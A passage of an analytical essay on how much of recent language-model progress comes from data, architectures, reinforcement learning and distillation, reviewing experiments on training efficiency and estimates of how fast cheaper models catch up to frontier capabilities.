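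Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data accounts for much of the progress that compute does not explain, which forecasters often attribute to algorithms. His main example is Qwen3, which has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3's training data included large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions close to the skills that benchmarks test. He also notes that Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, most of which he believes came from large AI laboratories.

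The Qwen3 example does not isolate the effect of data quality, because its dataset was also much larger and training on more text takes more compute. Millidge admits that he offers little detailed evidence and proposes a test in which old and new model designs are trained on old and new datasets, with compute held fixed.

Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han ran much the same test in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They chose a public training recipe and a public dataset to represent each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of the two with budgets of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest budget, switching from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, while switching from GPT-2's design to that of OLMo 2, a fully open model from the research institute Ai2, reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

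Multiplying these two figures gives 44×, but changing data and design together cut compute by only about 15×, or 1.57× a year. The compute savings therefore overlap considerably, even though Patel and Han found little interaction between data and design in the benchmark scores. Their yearly rate is about half the 3× of earlier estimates. They attribute the difference partly to using small models, which misses improvements that matter more at scale. They also tuned each recipe only lightly.

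A rough calculation in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* supports the same conclusion. Nanochat, a recent open project, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks with $73 of training, while training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes guesses that this 600× fall in cost consists of 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from engineering and 8× from data. These factors are guesses that happen to fit the total, so they add little to the evidence from the experiment.

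Some of these data gains require a stronger model, and many do not:

| Change to the data | Does it need a stronger model? |
|---|---|
| Removing duplicates and badly extracted pages | No |
| Keeping text that helps in small test runs | No |
| Filtering by a language model's quality scores | It needs a competent judge, which can be weaker than the model in training |
| Buying questions and solutions from human experts | No |
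| Keeping a model's own answers when a checker accepts them | No |
| Rewriting web pages in clearer form | Often not, since a small model can rephrase text |
| Copying solutions and reasoning the student could not produce | Yes |

Nanochat's dataset, FineWeb-Edu, is an example of the third row. Its makers used Llama 3 70B to score a sample of web pages for educational value, then trained a small classifier to score the rest the same way. This kind of scoring is useful to leaders as well as followers.

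A leader can make every gain in the table except the last, so a large share of data progress could in principle advance the frontier. It is less clear whether the gains would be as large there. Patel and Han suspect that strict filtering helps small models most, and that a developer who filters strictly for a very large model may run out of text and have to repeat it. Synthetic data might solve that problem, but they did not test it. If they are right, part of the 12× gain would appear when someone matches an old model with less compute but disappear in the largest runs.

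Training on a narrower range of material also helps a newer model reach a given benchmark score with less compute. Millidge expects that Llama 2 still knows more than Qwen3 about obscure forum posts, though few people need that knowledge and replacing it with mathematics is a real improvement. Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, doubts that models have become much better at learning from a given amount of data, and thinks they have mostly received more and better data.

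Data cannot easily explain all of the progress. Epoch AI finds the argument for data persuasive but notes that some studies try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still find very fast progress. Other estimates are based on loss over a fixed body of text, and training data aimed at benchmarks should do little to lower that loss.

### Published methods, hired staff and proof that something works

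A follower can use a better method in its next training run if it has a paper, published code or someone who has done the work before. The method doesn't limit the follower's model to the leader's level. After Hoffmann and colleagues published a better balance between model size and training data, any developer could apply it to a model larger than theirs. The leader normally gets the same improvement first, so followers who adopt it keep pace without closing the gap, unless their previous method was worse than the leader's.

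Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that followers with little compute depend on adopting other laboratories' methods, because laboratories with more compute make most of the important discoveries. OpenAI and Google, for example, developed modern transformer language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Followers can learn unpublished methods by hiring the leader's staff, but lower pay makes this harder. Epoch AI puts early-career salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic at about twice DeepSeek's, after adjusting for the cost of living, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

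Followers also make discoveries. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, said that a new architecture and better training and data recipes made its Kimi K3 model about 2.5 times as efficient to train as its predecessor. Moonshot published two of the architectural changes, so its rivals can now copy them.

A follower learns something from a leader's success even if the leader doesn't publish its method. Suppose there are ten plausible ways to train a new skill, only one works, and testing each takes 10²⁴ FLOP. A leader who tries them in random order needs 5.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP on average. A follower who can tell from the leader's announcement which approach worked needs 10²⁴. If the announcement shows only that some approach works, the follower still has to search, but it can commit more compute to the search with less risk of finding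 nothing. These savings are in experiment compute, so they do not appear in estimates based on final training runs. They also don't limit how good the follower's model can become.

### DeepSeek and o1

OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and reported 79.8% on AIME 2024, against 79.2% for o1. Many people thought DeepSeek had used much less training compute, but outsiders can't tell how much less because OpenAI has not published o1's figure. The short delay also made people ask how DeepSeek had caught up so quickly.

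Soon after R1's release, OpenAI said that DeepSeek might have improperly distilled OpenAI's models. In a February 2026 memo to a US House committee, OpenAI attributed DeepSeek's progress to continuing efforts to "free-ride" on American laboratories, according to *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026).

Copying o1's reasoning directly would have been difficult, because OpenAI showed users only a summary of it. DeepSeek's paper also describes training a model, R1-Zero, without worked solutions, so it did not need a teacher's traces. DeepSeek trained its base model using reinforcement learning with automatic checks on the final answers, which raised its score on AIME 2024 from 15.6% to 71.0%. For R1 itself, DeepSeek added a small set of worked examples at the start, which made the model's reasoning easier to read, and more training afterwards.

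R1-Zero is strong evidence that DeepSeek did not get its reasoning ability mainly by copying o1, although OpenAI's models may have helped earlier. DeepSeek has acknowledged that its base model was trained on web pages containing many answers written by OpenAI's models, but said it did not include those answers on purpose. Such answers could help because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model sometimes gets right, and a base model trained on many good solutions is more likely to produce some correct ones.

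Other developers later reproduced the main result on smaller models, which suggests that the method works without secret access to o1. DeepSeek also benefited from knowing that o1 existed. OpenAI had announced that reinforcement learning drove o1's gains and that its accuracy rose with more training and more time spent on each answer, so other laboratories knew which approach to pursue.

Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, thinks distillation explains only part of the success of Chinese models. His view fits the evidence on R1 better than OpenAI's account does. The strongest case for distillation is the smaller models DeepSeek released alongside R1, which were distilled from R1 itself.

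### Accusations of copying in 2026

The accusations have since become more specific. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says three Chinese laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributes over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. According to Anthropic, MiniMax's exchanges were mostly about coding and the use of software tools, and MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

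DeepSeek's requests to Claude show how varied distillation has become. In some, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out step by step the reasoning behind a finished answer, which produces traces even when the original reasoning is hidden. In others, it had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, so that the scores could guide reinforcement learning. OpenAI likewise said in its February letter, quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, that Chinese developers had moved from extracting reasoning to longer processes that combine synthetic data, data cleaning and training on preferences.

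SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from an American policy group, lists 28.8 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to operators linked to Alibaba between April and June 2026. In July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on OpenAI's outputs (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*). By 30 September, OpenAI was accusing Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). That accusation is compatible with Moonshot's claim of a 2.5× efficiency gain, because a better "data recipe" can include text from another company's model.

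These counts don't measure how much capability the copying transferred, which could have been large or small. At an average of 2,000 tokens each, 16 million exchanges would contain 32 billion tokens, about 0.2% of the text that DeepSeek used to pre-train R1's base model. But DeepSeek needed only 800,000 examples to turn ordinary models into good reasoners, and MiniMax's alleged total is sixteen times that. Nobody has independently verified the counts, and they include only the activity that Anthropic detected and attributed.

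Anthropic says that its rivals' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. It makes this claim while arguing for chip export controls, which it has long supported, and publishes no comparison of models trained with and without Claude's outputs. SCSP, which favours stronger protection, concedes that benchmark scores cannot separate a Chinese laboratory's own progress from gains from distillation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither a September advisory from US agencies nor Anthropic's figures measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole.

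In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), Millidge argues that Chinese laboratories would not slow down much if they lost access to stronger models' outputs. He thinks these outputs are very useful for getting a model started on reasoning but are far from the main source of progress. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback, worst for independent companies that lack the data of a large technology group. Both are informed but untested opinions.

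Lambert points out in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that the best open-weight models are now strong enough to serve as teachers for other models, which reduces followers' need for Claude or GPT. American companies also use open-weight models this way. Thinking Machines, a US start-up, pre-trained its Inkling model independently but began fine-tuning it with synthetic data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. If Moonshot did learn from American models, some of what Inkling learned may have come indirectly from those models, and no estimate of Inkling's training compute would include the compute used to train them.

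## Which improvements raise the frontier itself

An improvement raises the best attainable capability if it saves compute in the largest training runs and works without a model stronger than the one being trained. Copying a stronger model's answers does not qualify, because the developer of the strongest model has no stronger one to copy from. A text filter that helps only small models does not qualify either, because it saves no compute in the largest runs.

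It is usually easy to tell whether a method needs a stronger model, but much harder to tell whether it works at the largest scale, because few developers can afford to train a leading model twice to compare two methods. Researchers instead compare methods in small runs, and the saving may change with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* therefore treats the efficiency gain as a function of compute rather than a single number.

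Two new methods that each save 2× in a test at 10¹⁸ FLOP can't be distinguished by that test alone, but their savings may differ greatly at larger scales. If one method's saving grows by half with every tenfold increase in compute, and the other's shrinks by a tenth, the first reaches 34× at 10²⁵ FLOP and the second has disappeared by then.

### Swapping out the parts of a transformer

Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT trained every model in their comparison themselves, on the same public web text, so the results don't depend on a choice of published models. None of the models learned from a teacher model. The team started with a modern transformer of only 3.6 million parameters, replaced one part at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

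| Part of the model or training method | Newer version | Older version | Compute saved by the newer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function applied inside each layer | SwiGLU | GeLU | 1.17× |
| Way of marking word order | Rotary encoding | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| Where the model rescales its internal values | Before each layer | After each layer | 1.87× |
| Schedule for the size of training steps | Cosine decay | Earlier schedules | Under 1.05× |
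| Rule for updating parameters (the optimiser) | AdamW | SGD | 1.87× |

Multiplying such figures overstates the total. When the team reverted four parts at once, multiplying the individual results gave an expected difference of 3.43×, but the measured difference was 1.33×. An old part may work worse among modern ones than it did in its original design. Overall, the changes that save about the same factor at every scale came to less than 10×.

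### An advantage that grows with compute

By contrast, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the leading design before it, appears to grow with compute. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary, while a transformer can look back at every earlier token directly. Gundlach's team trained both designs at a range of sizes, with transformers of up to 29 million parameters. Epoch AI reads the results as showing that the transformer needed 6.3× less compute at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26× less at 3 × 10¹⁶. The saving at 10¹⁵ FLOP sometimes appears as about 8× because versions of the paper differ slightly.

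The fitted curves show how fast the advantage grows. After subtracting the irreducible loss, the transformer's loss falls in proportion to C^(−0.093) and the LSTM's in proportion to C^(−0.067). Setting the two losses equal gives

saving ∝ C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ C^0.39

where C is the transformer's training compute. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the saving by about 2.4. A transformer built from 2017-style parts has an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one, so the newer parts help by a similar factor at every scale.

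Chinchilla scaling, the better balance between parameters and data that Hoffmann and colleagues found, also saves more compute in larger runs. Gundlach's team assumed that Hoffmann's formula for loss is correct and calculated how much compute the earlier rule wastes. Their equation gives almost no saving at 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 1.8× at 10²¹ and about 7× at 10²³.

Chinchilla scaling saves more at larger scales because the earlier rule gets worse there, but a developer can gain from dropping that rule only once. Leading developers don't take the full saving. Patel and Han note in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* that these developers train models on up to 100 times more text than the Chinchilla balance recommends for the model's size. This uses extra training compute but produces smaller models that are cheaper to run.

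### From 10¹⁸ FLOP to 10²³

Gundlach's team extrapolated these results to 2 × 10²³ FLOP, which they used as the compute frontier for 2025. At that scale, they estimate a total saving of 21,400× over an LSTM. The move to transformers accounts for 846× and Chinchilla scaling for nearly 10×. Together these make up 3.9 of the 4.3 orders of magnitude gained (91%), and all the other improvements combined contribute a factor of about 2.5.

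The main result extrapolates the curves by five orders of magnitude or more, because the experiments stop near 10¹⁸ FLOP and those with LSTMs stop below 10¹⁷. Epoch AI points out that the advantage might grow at a different rate at larger scales. It also notes that the assumed frontier comes from a trend line for notable models in general. The largest runs use far more compute than that trend line gives, and even the base model of DeepSeek's R1 used more than ten times as much.

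Small errors in the slopes also change the total a lot. An appendix to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives a total saving of 3,360× at the compute available in 2023. If the gap between the two exponents is 25% smaller or larger, the saving becomes 485× or 35,860×, even if the curves still match the experiments at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The main text gives 6,930× for 2012 to 2023, or 2.2× a year, while Ho and colleagues estimated 22,000× from published models. Because the range is so wide, the agreement of these two estimates to within a factor of about three is weak confirmation.

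Earlier research gives the claim mixed support. According to the paper's review, a study of speech models also found that transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs. Another study compared several designs, including a mixture of the two, and found little difference in how they benefit from more data. The paper's experiments are good evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with scale within the range they cover, but the 846× figure is much less certain.

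### Old ideas that pay more each year

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* warns that when an advantage grows with compute, larger training runs can look like better algorithms. Gundlach's team gives the example of a developer who keeps training the same modern design and only increases the compute, at the historical rate of 4.2× a year. The developer's efficiency appears to improve by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but remains 2× that of an ordinary transformer.

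The transformer raised the frontier when developers adopted it, because it let them reach a lower loss with the same large budget. Its advantage has grown since then because budgets have grown, not because of new ideas. A developer who uses the same method again with the same budget gets the same model, so the frontier factor is 1.

The experiments don't rule out another change in slope, from a design that improves faster with scale than the transformer. Such a design could look unimpressive in small tests, where the transformer's advantage was 6.3×, smaller than the team estimates for large runs.

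### Methods that show no benefit in small models

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a guest essay in Epoch AI's newsletter, describes how another team, at the University of Chicago, tried to sort improvements by whether they help at small scale. The team calls an improvement compute-independent if it already helps small models and keeps helping larger ones, and compute-dependent if it helps only with a lot of compute. They surveyed the literature and then tested several methods on a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters.

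*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) found that three compute-independent methods (layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention) together gave an efficiency gain of about 3.5×, while the compute-dependent methods had no effect or slightly harmed the model. Drawing on the literature, Josephson estimates that the transformer gives a gain of 10× to 50× in large models, and that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the total gain so far.

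The experiment supports only part of this, because a test at one size can show that a method doesn't help a small model, but the claim that it helps a large one comes from the literature. The categories also mix different kinds of benefit. Multi-query attention, one of the compute-dependent methods, mainly reduces the memory needed to run a model, and Josephson gives its training gain as 1×. FlashAttention computes the same result as ordinary attention but moves less data, so it mainly saves time rather than FLOP.

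Some methods make large training runs possible, and comparisons of small runs can't measure that benefit. As models grow, training can become unstable, chips can run out of memory, and moving data between them can take too long. Patel and Han argue that much of the value of better designs has come from removing such obstacles. If the old method fails at 10²⁵ FLOP, a new one that works there raises the best attainable capability, even if it saves no compute at 10¹⁹ FLOP.

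Josephson's main real-model example is DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1. Its final training run took 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on more powerful H100s. Josephson credits a more compact form of attention, lower-precision arithmetic and a mixture-of-experts design. The comparison shows that these methods work in a large run, but not how much each one saved, because the two developers also used different data.

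### Mixture-of-experts, optimisers and filtered text

A mixture-of-experts model divides some of its layers into many smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them, so it can have many more parameters for the same compute per token. Training one doesn't require a teacher model, and models as large as DeepSeek-V3 use the design. From published comparisons, Gundlach's team estimated that it reduces training compute by about 2×. One study reported 3×, but it didn't compare models at their best balance of size and data. Nobody has established whether the reduction grows with scale, so applying the 2× estimate to the largest runs is an assumption.

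Better optimisers don't require a teacher model either. AdamW's compute saving over SGD stayed about the same across the sizes that Gundlach's team tested, and a study of Muon, a newer optimiser, likewise found little change in the slope of the scaling curve. A constant saving is useful to a leading developer because it applies in full to the largest run, although it doesn't grow with the run. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* counts Muon and DeepSeek's new form of attention among the signs that algorithms were contributing more by 2025 than in the previous few years.

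Filtering text is less certain to raise the frontier because the saving may shrink in large models. Hans Gundlach's later essay, *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, compares OpenAI's original GPT-2 models with replications trained on FineWeb-Edu, a filtered dataset. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, the smallest replication matched its original with about a tenth of the training tokens. The largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, needed a quarter to a third of the tokens.

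OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on the same text about ten times over, and its balance of model size and data was especially poor for the small model. The replications corrected both problems, so these savings don't come from better text alone. Gundlach guesses that text quality by itself accounts for a 2× to 4× saving. Larger experiments give similar numbers. Gundlach's team cites a study with runs of 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP in which the makers of one filtered dataset claimed a tenfold saving, but most common web datasets were within 3× of one another. Filtering therefore probably raises the frontier by less than small-model tests suggest.

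### A race to a fixed loss

The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. The model is about the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters), and it must reach a loss of 3.28 on a set of web pages. Contestants all use the same data and don't train on a teacher model's outputs, so the contest shows how much can be gained from better designs, optimisers and code alone.

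The starting time in May 2024 was 45 minutes. By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the time to 1.43 minutes, a 31× speedup, according to an April analysis by METR (2026). A new record in June cut it to 77.34 seconds, according to a post collected in Backlist's *@ypwang61* (2026). That makes the total speedup about 35×. Gundlach estimates that nearly all the time saved came from using fewer FLOP, with other improvements contributing only about 1.1×.

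Much of this progress was catch-up with published research. METR used an AI model to help sort the records by where each idea came from. Methods taken directly from papers or software libraries contributed 6.7×, adaptations of existing methods 3.0×, and ideas invented in the contest 1.6×. The invented ideas alone come to about 1.3× a year. This figure is rough because the line between adapting and inventing is a matter of judgement.

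Gundlach spreads the progress over the seven years since GPT-2, because the contest started from an old design and quickly added methods that others had already developed. That gives about 1.6× a year with the data held fixed, close to the 1.58× a year that Gundlach's team estimates for models trained with around 10¹⁸ FLOP. Both figures are well below the 2.8× a year that Ho and colleagues found in published models. Better data and the transformer's growing advantage in larger runs could each explain part of the difference.

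The speedrun's target is an old capability, so the contest measures a catch-up gain. Whether a winning idea also helps leaders depends on how well it scales. Muon, the contest's third record, did scale, and the developers of large models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted it. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Andrej Karpathy, the AI researcher whose code the contest started from, says that many improvements in his nanochat project also came from the speedrun. Nanochat's target is the score of the largest GPT-2, which has twelve times as many parameters as the speedrun's model.

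Other ideas probably won't scale. Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, has said this about some of them, and contestants can train faster by choosing settings that suit only one model size. Gundlach found similar speedups at 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, with a slightly larger one for the small model. None of the ideas had an advantage that clearly grew with scale, as the transformer's does. A model with 1.5 billion parameters is tiny by current standards, so these results are weak evidence about the largest runs.

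Ideas are also far easier to test in the contest than on a leading model. Contributors told METR (2026) that a 1% improvement takes roughly 16 hours of work. On a separate track that allows changes mainly to the optimiser, two AI agents made about 10,000 training runs in two weeks and cut the number of training steps from 2,990 to 2,930, according to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026). A developer can't make 10,000 runs at the scale of a leading model, so it has to judge from smaller runs which ideas will still work at that scale.

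### Reinforcement learning and the gains of 2025

Reinforcement learning for reasoning raised the frontier with o1, and R1-Zero showed that it works without a teacher's reasoning traces. How much it helps depends on how good the base model already is. If a model solves a certain kind of problem once in a million attempts, 64 attempts will almost certainly all fail, and training has no success to strengthen. If a better base model succeeds once in twenty attempts, 64 attempts produce about three correct answers to learn from. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* argues that reinforcement learning started to work when it did partly because better pre-training had made base models good enough to earn some reward. Like the transformer, reinforcement learning helps strong models much more than weak ones, but its benefit depends on base-model quality as well as compute.

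The experiments on transformers and LSTMs can't detect these gains because they measure only loss on ordinary web text. They also use only one dataset, so they can't show what better data adds. If the loss estimates are right, everything the team left out contributed a gain of only about 3× between 2012 and 2023. Better data and post-training could still have contributed far more to a model's ability to solve math problems or write software.

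Recent progress suggests that better data and reinforcement learning have raised the frontier. Epoch AI notes that models became more capable during 2025 without much growth in training compute. GPT-5, for example, outperformed GPT-4.5 although OpenAI probably used less compute to train it. Techniques whose advantage grows only with compute can't explain much of that improvement. Epoch AI thinks better data is the more likely explanation, while Patel and Han attribute many of the gains of the past two years to reinforcement learning. Neither supports this view with a controlled experiment at the frontier.

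Public estimates of training compute often leave out post-training, so total compute may have grown more in 2025 than they show. If so, some of the improvement came from more compute for reinforcement learning, and the efficiency gain was smaller than it looks. But developers still had to find a way to turn that compute into better reasoning, and the leaders did so without a stronger model to learn from.

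## Measuring catch-up from the cheapest model at each level

The most direct way to measure catch-up is to choose a level of capability, find the models that reached it with the least training compute, and see how quickly that compute fell. Epoch AI calls this the "lines on a graph" approach. Aaron Scher used it in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), an analysis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. He estimates that the compute fell by 16× to 60× a year, based on models released between March 2023 and September 2025. Ho and colleagues had found about 3× a year for pre-training up to 2023.

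Scher compares finished models, so the results include gains from post-training, which explains part of the difference. The rest is harder to interpret because each line passes through only a few models, some of which used far more compute than was needed to reach the level.

### A line for each level

Scher took capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which then averaged ten benchmarks, and training compute from Epoch AI's database, after correcting a few entries. The main analysis uses only models whose compute estimates Epoch AI rates as "confident" or "likely". The procedure has four steps:

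1. Choose a minimum score, such as 30, and list the models that reach it in order of release.
2. Keep the first model, and then each later one that took less training compute than any before it.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of these models' compute against their release dates.
4. Repeat for minimum scores from 5 to 65, five points apart, and combine the slopes.

The fitted line has the form

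log₁₀ C = a − bt

where t is time in years, so the compute needed falls by a factor of 10^b each year. Suppose the first model to reach a score took 10²⁵ FLOP, a second took 3.2 × 10²⁴ six months later, and a third took 10²⁴ after another six months. Then b is 1 and the rate is 10× a year. A model that took 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP nine months after the first would not count, because a cheaper one already existed.

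Each model counts at every minimum score it passes, so a model can set the starting compute for scores far below its own. GPT-4, which scored 21.5, is the first model in the data at 5, 10, 15 and 20. GPT-3.5 Turbo came out earlier and scored 8.3, but it is left out because it has no public compute estimate. The line for a score of 5 therefore starts with GPT-4's compute, which probably makes the fall in required compute look too steep.

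### From 2× to 30,000× a year

| Minimum score | Models that reach it | Models on the line | First and last model on the line | Fall in compute per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 7 | Mar 2023, Aug 2025 | 16× |
| 10 | 67 | 3 | Mar 2023, Apr 2024 | 70× |
| 15 | 57 | 6 | Mar 2023, Jul 2025 | 11× |
| 20 | 51 | 8 | Mar 2023, Jul 2025 | 8.6× |
| 25 | 39 | 7 | Jul 2024, Jul 2025 | 210× |
| 30 | 31 | 5 | Dec 2024, Sep 2025 | 17× |
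| 35 | 30 | 5 | Jan 2025, Sep 2025 | 26× |
| 40 | 22 | 6 | Jan 2025, Sep 2025 | 16× |
| 45 | 15 | 6 | Feb 2025, Sep 2025 | 30,000× |
| 50 | 10 | 2 | Aug 2025, Sep 2025 | 2.1× |
| 55 | 6 | 2 | Aug 2025, Sep 2025 | 11× |
| 60 | 3 | 2 | Aug 2025, Sep 2025 | 5.7× |

The line for level 65 has only one model, so it has no slope. The median rate across the other twelve levels is 16× a year, a halving time of 2.9 months.

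Scher's higher figure, 60× a year, is a weighted mean of the slopes (1.76 OOM a year, or 57×, before rounding). Scher chose the weights by judgement, giving 5 to 9 to each score up to 45 and zero to higher scores, where the lines cover less than two months. Without the line at 45, the weighted mean falls to about 25× a year, while the median stays at 16×, so the median is the better summary.

Other ways of selecting the models give similar results. With only the "confident" compute estimates, the median is 13× and the weighted mean 47×. With only models released since July 2024, they are 17× and 71×. This second test matters because Artificial Analysis had estimated some older models' scores rather than measuring them, and did not explain its method.

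Scher's overall estimate for catch-up, which also takes the earlier literature into account, is 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. The Rosetta Stone paper used much the same method on ECI scores and got a median of about 10×. Epoch AI's essay reviews these and other estimates and gives a guess of 10× a year for efficiency gains in general, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×.

### A check with two Qwen models

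Scher also compared two Alibaba models. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later, took about 7.8 × 10²³, eleven times less, and outperformed the older model with its reasoning mode on. The compute needed would fall elevenfold in 7.1 months at a rate of 57× a year and in 10.4 months at 16× a year, so the pair fits the faster trend well.

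This comparison avoids some problems of the fitted lines because both models come from one developer and Scher calculated their compute by hand. It is still weak evidence for the general rate, because Scher chose the two models partly because each was near the efficiency frontier when it came out, and such models produce steep lines.

The newer model also wrote about 60 million tokens on the index's tests, compared with 8.5 million for the older one. But reasoning doesn't explain the whole saving. Scher found that the two base models, before post-training, performed about equally well on a different set of benchmarks. Most of the elevenfold saving had therefore already appeared in pre-training, where Qwen3 learned from large amounts of synthetic text.

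### Wasteful first models

The 30,000× line starts with xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which passed the same minimum score with far less compute, by Epoch AI's estimate. As Scher points out, nobody discovered methods an order of magnitude more efficient in that week. Anthropic had trained its model before it could learn anything from Grok 3's release, so the difference shows only that the two companies were not equally efficient.

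Short gaps between models exaggerate such differences. Epoch AI gives the example of Grok 4 and GPT-5, which came out about a month apart and performed similarly, though GPT-5 used about a fifth of the compute. A fivefold fall every month would compound to a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, in a year. When Scher included models with less certain compute estimates, Grok 4 became the first model at scores of 50 and above, and the rates at those scores ranged from about 10⁸ to 10¹⁶ a year.

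The invented example shows how the length of the period affects the error. If training the first model had wasted compute and used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 10²⁵, the measured rate would rise from 10× a year to 50×. If the same three models had been spread evenly over two years, it would rise from 3.2× to 7.1×. The waste is a one-off factor of five in both cases, but it raises the annual rate less over a longer period.

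Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, argued in the comments on Scher's analysis that the whole result came from inefficiently trained first models. Many people believe that Meta and xAI trained Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 inefficiently and made up for it with a lot of compute. Shah suggested reporting separate rates for catching up with Grok or Llama and for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini, because a combined figure describes neither rate.

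Scher removed both models and repeated the analysis. The weighted mean fell from 57× to 44×, and the median stayed at 16×. The lines at 30, 35 and 40, which had never included either model, gave 16× to 26× a year. Without Grok 3, the line at 45 still gave about 3,300× a year. Shah accepted that the original objection was wrong, though the drop in the mean is still large for removing two models.

Scher also tested every line by removing one model at a time, recalculating which models belonged on it, and refitting it. The line at 20, which has eight models, gave rates between about 8× and 33× a year. The line at 10, which has three, gave rates from 1.15× to about 10 million× a year, depending on which model was removed. Individual lines with few models are therefore unreliable, and only the typical rate across many lines is informative.

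Taking the median limits the effect of one unusual model, but it doesn't correct an error that most of the lines share. The first model to reach a level often comes from a developer with a large budget and little reason to economise. If many first models used two or three times the compute they needed, most lines would be too steep and the median would be too high.

### Missing models and errors in compute

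Closed models add another uncertainty because their developers rarely publish training compute. With a reliable compute figure, OpenAI's o1 would have been the first model at Grok 3's level, and it plausibly took less compute than Grok 3. If so, including o1 would have removed Grok 3 from the line and made the line less steep.

Missing models can also make the measured rate too low. If a company trains a very efficient small model and keeps its training compute secret, the line ends higher than it should. Shah expected this to be more common than the opposite effect, and so expected the true rate of catch-up on benchmark scores to be higher than the measured one. The sizes of both effects are unknown.

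The method keeps only the lowest compute estimate at each date, so errors in the estimates do not cancel out. If Epoch AI's estimate for a later model is ten times too low, the method will probably keep it, whereas an estimate ten times too high would be ignored. An early version of Scher's analysis gave rates of around 200× a year, mostly because of wrong estimates for two models, Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Aya Expanse 8B. Scher corrected the errors that stood out, but smaller ones probably remain.

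### Easy and hard thresholds

The choice of capability level affects the result even when the compute figures are accurate. In work published by Epoch AI, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu made this argument about image recognition to criticize Hernandez and Brown's method. If the target is easy, better methods look unimportant because the old ones can reach it with a little more compute. Better methods look all-important when the target is hard, because the old ones might need an enormous amount of compute to reach it, or never reach it.

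The compute saved by switching from one method to another can depend on the target error rate. Suppose that an old image classifier's error rate is 20% + 20%/√C, where C is training compute in arbitrary units, and a new one's is 10% + 20%/√C. To reach 35% error, the old classifier needs 1.78 units and the new one 0.64, so the new method reduces compute by a factor of 2.8. To reach 22%, they need 100 and 2.8 units, a reduction by a factor of 36. At 20%, the factor is infinite because the old classifier can't reach that error rate with any finite amount of compute.

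Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that the choice of target can change the measured rate by about a factor of ten. To avoid choosing a single target, they fitted a scaling law to about a hundred image models. They found that better methods had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, or increasing it 2.5× a year. Their 95% interval for the doubling time is 4 to 25 months, which includes Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16 months.

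The problem is milder in language models. A catch-up line starts only when somebody has reached the level, so the starting compute is never infinite, though it can still be very high if the first developer pushed an old method close to its limit. Scher's rates do not rise steadily with the score, so this problem doesn't explain the pattern in the table. The lines at high scores are too short and have too few models to show whether the compute needed falls faster at harder levels.

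### Higher scores from practice and longer answers

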